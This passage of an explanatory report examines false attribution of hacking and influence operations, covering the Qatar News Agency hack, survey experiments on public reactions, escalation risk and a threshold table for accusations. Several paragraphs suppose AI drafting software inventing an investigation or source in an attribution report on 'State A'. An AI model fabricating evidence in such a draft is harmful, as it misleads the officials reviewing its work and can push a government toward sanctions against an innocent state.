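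Both accounts could be partly right if the UAE hired Russian hackers. The later account is stronger because it rests on specific conversations, but the officials spoke anonymously and released no evidence. The UAE's ambassador called the story false, and its minister of state for foreign affairs, Anwar Gargash, repeated the denial in London, as DW reports. Qatar's Government Communications Office overstated the evidence in *Qatar regrets the involvement of the UAE in the hacking of QNA*, which treated the newspaper story as unequivocal proof of the hacking.

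The false quotations were probably a pretext for the blockade, as Qatar's Government Communications Office argues in *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018). The four governments had heard Qatar's denial 12 days before they cut relations. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had made similar accusations against Qatar in 2013, including that it supported the Muslim Brotherhood. If senior Emirati officials planned the hack, they would have known the quotations were false.

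The timing also suggests preparation. Qatari investigators found that the hackers had installed a file in April, and automated accounts were promoting an anti-Qatar hashtag four days before the false report appeared, according to Al-Bab's *Robots and Russians* (2017). Neither fact identifies the hackers. Even as a pretext, the fake remarks gave the four governments a fresh grievance to present to their own citizens and to Washington, and without them the break might have come later or been milder.

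The false claim that did the most harm in the affair was the one powerful neighbours wanted to use. The suspicion of Russia had no comparable effect. Russia denied responsibility, and there is no sign that the United States punished it for the hack. No government had formally accused Moscow, and its relations with the United States were already poor.

### What survey experiments show about public reactions

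Voters can push a government to retaliate or make retaliation politically risky. In March and April 2018, Tomz and Weeks surveyed 2,948 American adults about an imagined 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned people to scenarios in which China, Turkey or Pakistan stayed out of the election, endorsed a candidate, made threats, or took action such as manipulating information or voting machines. When the country stayed out, 5% disapproved of its conduct. An endorsement raised disapproval by 35 percentage points, according to the researchers' summary quoted by Election Law Blog.

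Americans were much more tolerant of foreign interference when it helped their own party. According to a summary published by Stanford IRiSS, a social science institute, Democrats' confidence in the result and in American democracy dropped by 22 to 45 points when a foreign country used endorsements or threats to help the Republican candidate, but hardly changed when it helped the Democrat. Republicans reacted similarly. But *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Tomz and Weeks, 2020) found that Americans rejected military retaliation even when the interference targeted their own party.

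The experiment's scenarios presented the interference as fact, and participants reacted to what they read, so a false report that they believed would presumably have had the same effect. A mistaken attribution could therefore damage trust in an election that no foreign state had interfered in, mainly among supporters of the losing side. However, these were immediate reactions to a hypothetical story, and the experiment does not show how long such distrust lasts.

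Real accusations come with doubt. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, tested the effect of that doubt with a discrete-choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between scenarios that differ in several ways at once. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), the 2,025 American participants might compare a cyberattack that intelligence agencies were 70% certain came from China with one they were 40% certain came from the United Kingdom. The scenarios also varied the proposed retaliation and the risk of escalation.

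Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but it also depended on the suspect. Georgia Tech reports that people gave allies more benefit of the doubt than rivals, and that this distinction mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats. This makes errors about rivals especially hard to stop. An AI-drafted attribution may name a usual suspect because that state is often blamed in the training data, a reviewer may find the name plausible, and the public may then demand less proof.

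The result also shows why a small change in wording matters. In the worked example of State A, fabricated evidence raised the probability of guilt from 60% to 96%. Voters who heard the higher figure would be more willing to support retaliation and would not be able to tell that the extra certainty came from a fabrication.

People do not automatically believe officials who say they are certain, though. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* describes a survey and two experiments on how Americans judge claims about who carried out a cyberattack when politicians, intelligence agencies or independent groups endorse those claims. It reports polarisation, particularly over the threat from Russia. Half the country may therefore doubt an accusation even if it is accurate, while the other half may believe it even if it is false.

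### Why cyber incidents seldom escalate

States often hack one another but rarely respond to hacks with military force. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) compares three explanations. The first is that people see a hack as less serious than a bomb, even if both disable the same power station. The second is that most cyberattacks do little damage. The third is that cyberattacks are covert, and a victim who is unsure of the culprit, or who learns its identity months later, has less reason to strike back. Hedgecock and Sukin argue that this third explanation matters most. Their survey experiment varied how certain the attribution was and when it arrived.

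Other surveys support parts of each explanation. After the discovery in 2020 of the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders entered US government networks through a software update, politicians of both parties called for retaliation. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reported that the public was sceptical, although it usually supports retaliation after physical attacks. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed 2,028 people television reports of cyber and conventional terrorism. Only lethal cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation. Influence operations almost never kill anyone directly, so on this evidence they should produce even less support.

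Given these findings, a government that wrongly blames State A for a network of fake accounts is very unlikely to start a war. It will probably respond as governments do when they blame the right state, by issuing a statement, imposing sanctions or expelling diplomats.

The findings are less useful for predicting how an innocent state would respond. The surveys asked citizens of the country under attack, whereas a falsely accused state sees itself as the victim. It knows immediately who made the accusation, so covertness does not restrain its response. Its leaders also know that it did not run the operation, and may wrongly conclude that the accuser invented the story to justify sanctions it already wanted. If the accuser truthfully explained that its drafting software had made up a source, they might take that for another lie.

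But governments regularly dismiss accusations they consider false and do little else. The Soviet Union answered the Zinoviev accusation with diplomatic notes, and Russia answered the Qatar story with a remark to the press. These are only two cases, and in both the accused had good reasons for restraint, such as the Soviet government's wish for the British loan.

There is good evidence that a false attribution would not usually lead to violence. The risk is higher when the states are already close to fighting, or when the accused state takes the accusation as a sign that an attack is coming. Section 707 of the US Senate's intelligence bill would fund research on this kind of inadvertent escalation. So far, there is hardly any evidence about how an innocent government would behave in a crisis.

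### The costs of being wrong

A false accusation makes later true ones easier to dismiss. Suppose an agency publicly accuses 80% of the guilty states it investigates and 4% of the innocent ones. Its accusations then have a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 4, or 20, so an accusation would raise an outsider's estimate that a state is guilty from 20% to 83%. If outsiders discover false accusations and conclude that the agency accuses 16% of innocent states, the ratio drops to 5 and the same accusation raises their estimate only to 56%. An ally might support sanctions at 83% but not at 56%.

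The loss of trust can last a long time and affect more than foreign policy. Labour politicians suspected for decades that the civil service and intelligence agencies had plotted against them, and Bennett notes that the Zinoviev letter has come up in Parliament and the press in every decade since. MacDonald himself discouraged these accusations because he thought discrediting the civil service would harm the country.

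An accusation can directly harm the people it labels as foreign agents. The ordinary Americans on the Hamilton 68 list lost little because the list was secret, though politicians and journalists dismissed views like theirs as Russian. A government that treats an opinion as support for a hostile state can also punish its own citizens for holding it. In the Gulf, the UAE threatened up to 15 years in prison for expressing sympathy with Qatar. Arab Center Washington DC's *The GCC Crisis* reports that people were arrested over their views and online activity.

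A false accusation also helps the real culprit escape. While British ministers defended the Zinoviev letter as genuine, they had no reason to look for its forger. Accurate attribution does not always lead to consequences either. Chua notes that the UAE faced no public censure or other consequences after US officials blamed it for the hack, and he warns that this could encourage others. The UAE escaped consequences partly because the officials accused it in an anonymous briefing to a newspaper, which does not commit a government to anything.

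False evidence can do damage even when officials suspect it is false. James Comey, then director of the FBI, told lawmakers that a Russian intelligence item was one reason he bypassed his superiors in 2016 when he announced that Hillary Clinton would not face charges over her private email server. The item suggested that the attorney general had promised to protect Clinton. According to WTVR, the FBI came to believe that the email described in the item was fake, but feared that Russia would release it and discredit the investigation. An invented document in an AI draft could have a similar effect if it leaked before the agency withdrew it.

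### The cost of silence

Refusing to accuse any state until the proof is perfect would protect guilty states as well as innocent ones. The operators could continue, and voters would not learn that a foreign government was behind what they were reading. Other countries might act on a falsehood. In the Gulf crisis, US officials named the UAE almost eight weeks after the hack and six weeks after the blockade began. By then Yemen, the Maldives and others had also broken with Qatar. Earlier disclosure would probably not have deterred the four main governments, but it might have influenced those that joined under Saudi pressure.

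A simple rule helps to compare the two kinds of cost. If *p* is the probability that the suspect is guilty, an accusation is worthwhile when:

> *p* × benefit if right > (1 − *p*) × harm if wrong

The benefit includes avoiding all the harm that silence would have caused. If being wrong does twice as much harm as being right does good, *p* must be above 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%. The table uses illustrative ratios for three responses.

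| Response | Harm if wrong ÷ benefit if right | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the matter privately with the suspected state | 0.5 | 33% |
| Name the state publicly | 2 | 67% |
| Name it and impose sanctions | 9 | 90% |

For State A, the genuine evidence supported a probability of 60%, which justifies only the private approach. With the invented investigation and the bulletin that repeated it, the probability appeared to be 96%, enough for sanctions. If a reviewer removed the investigation but left the bulletin, the probability would be 82%, still enough for the government to name State A publicly. An error does its damage by moving the estimate past one of these thresholds. If the genuine evidence had already supported 95%, the same fabrication would have embarrassed the agency without changing the decision.

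The relative harm of silence and a false accusation depends on the circumstances. Shortly before an election, silence does more harm than usual because voters cannot take back their votes, but so does a false accusation, because the accused party has no time to recover. An accuser can reduce the harm of being wrong by choosing a reversible response or by claiming less. Saying "The accounts operated from State A, and we do not know who directed them" warns the public almost as well as accusing State A's government, and is much easier to correct.

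Waiting is useful only if someone uses the time to check. The Foreign Office had the Zinoviev letter for two weeks before it protested, which was long enough to ask for the original and read Finney's report.
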